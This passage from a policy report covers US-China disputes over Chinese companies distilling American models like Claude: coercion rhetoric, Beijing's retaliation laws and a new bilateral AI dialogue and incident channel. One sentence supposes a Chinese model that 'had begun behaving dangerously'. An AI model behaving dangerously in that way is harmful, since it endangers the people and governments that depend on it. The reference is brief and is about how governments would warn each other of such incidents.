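### Each side's charge of coercion

Huizenga accused China of "economic coercion" before Xinhua's translators used the word "coercion" against Washington. In the same statement, quoted in PYMNTS's *Chinese AI Firms Could Face Penalties for Copying US Models*, he also accused China of "theft of US intellectual property". The charge of theft is at least arguable, but the charge of coercion hardly fits, because someone who secretly collects Claude's answers makes no demand of Anthropic. If the Chinese companies did what Anthropic alleges, they deceived it rather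 than coerced it.

The word "suppression" fits the House bill better. Just Security, which supports the bill, writes that it "creates the conditions for coercive diplomacy". Washington would gather evidence, name the companies and threaten them with penalties, then withhold the penalties if the companies ended their distillation campaigns and made verifiable commitments. The bill deliberately lets the president choose whether to impose penalties, because automatic ones would leave Washington nothing to bargain with.

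Xinhua translated Guo's phrase loosely as "technological coercion," but that describes the threats against distillers fairly well, because they come with a demand that a company could meet. Such coercion isn't necessarily wrong, since governments routinely threaten fraudsters with penalties. Individual companies have no comparable way to avoid the chip controls, so Guo's original word describes those better.

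### What China could do in return

The Chinese government has several legal tools for the "resolute countermeasures" it promised in September. Under rules from 2020, the commerce ministry can put foreign companies on an "unreliable entity list" and bar them from trading with China or investing there. The Export Control Law of the same year lets the government restrict exports of sensitive goods. During a tariff dispute in 2025, China showed how much such restrictions could hurt when it required licences to export several rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for powerful magnets.

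The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 best fits a dispute over sanctions. It allows the government to freeze the assets in China of people and organisations that help make or carry out discriminatory measures against the country, and to refuse them visas. Chinese companies can also sue those who carry out such measures. If Washington blacklisted Moonshot, an American cloud company with business in China might be penalised in the United States for serving Moonshot and sued in China for refusing to.

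It is unclear whether Beijing has used any of these instruments over distillation. None of them appears in the September statement, as Xinhua reported it. After the October measures the commerce ministry urged Washington to withdraw its restrictions on Chinese companies, but China Daily reports no retaliation.

Beijing may not have thought the condition in its September warning was met, since the warning covered only measures taken in the name of fighting distillation. The sanctions of October 19 concerned trade secrets and the November rule concerned computing power, so Beijing could object to both without having to carry out that threat.

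China also lacks a convenient target for retaliation. Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer their models in China, so a ban on doing business there would cost them little. Punishing Nvidia would hurt Chinese developers who still want its chips. Restricting rare earth exports would hurt American industry badly, but it would endanger a trade truce that both governments were trying to extend.

### The summit and the AI dialogue

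Before the May summit, according to The Next Web, China wanted looser technology controls and the removal of its companies from American blacklists, and the United States wanted China to stop distilling American models and smuggling chips. Trump and Xi instead agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments, which required no concessions from either side. Over the following months, officials discussed distillation privately in Chengdu while Bessent publicly threatened sanctions.

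Xi still made his state visit to the United States from September 23 to 25, about two weeks after the three security agencies published their advisory. The two governments had already held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that during the visit they agreed to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, hold another round of the dialogue in November and set up a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents.

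Neither report mentions distillation, and the new channel probably won't help with it. Bessent described the channel as a way for either side to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. Beijing might use it to tell Washington that a Chinese model had begun behaving dangerously, but Anthropic's complaint that Alibaba had been collecting Claude's answers doesn't concern that kind of incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

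The dialogue is a more promising place to discuss distillation, because the first round took place within the trade talks, where the two sides also discuss tariffs and investment. China's commerce ministry had offered in September to hold discussions there. Despite the agreement, Washington acted against DeepSeek less than four weeks after Xi's visit and restricted access to chips in the month when the next round was due. As of November 17, that round had not taken place.
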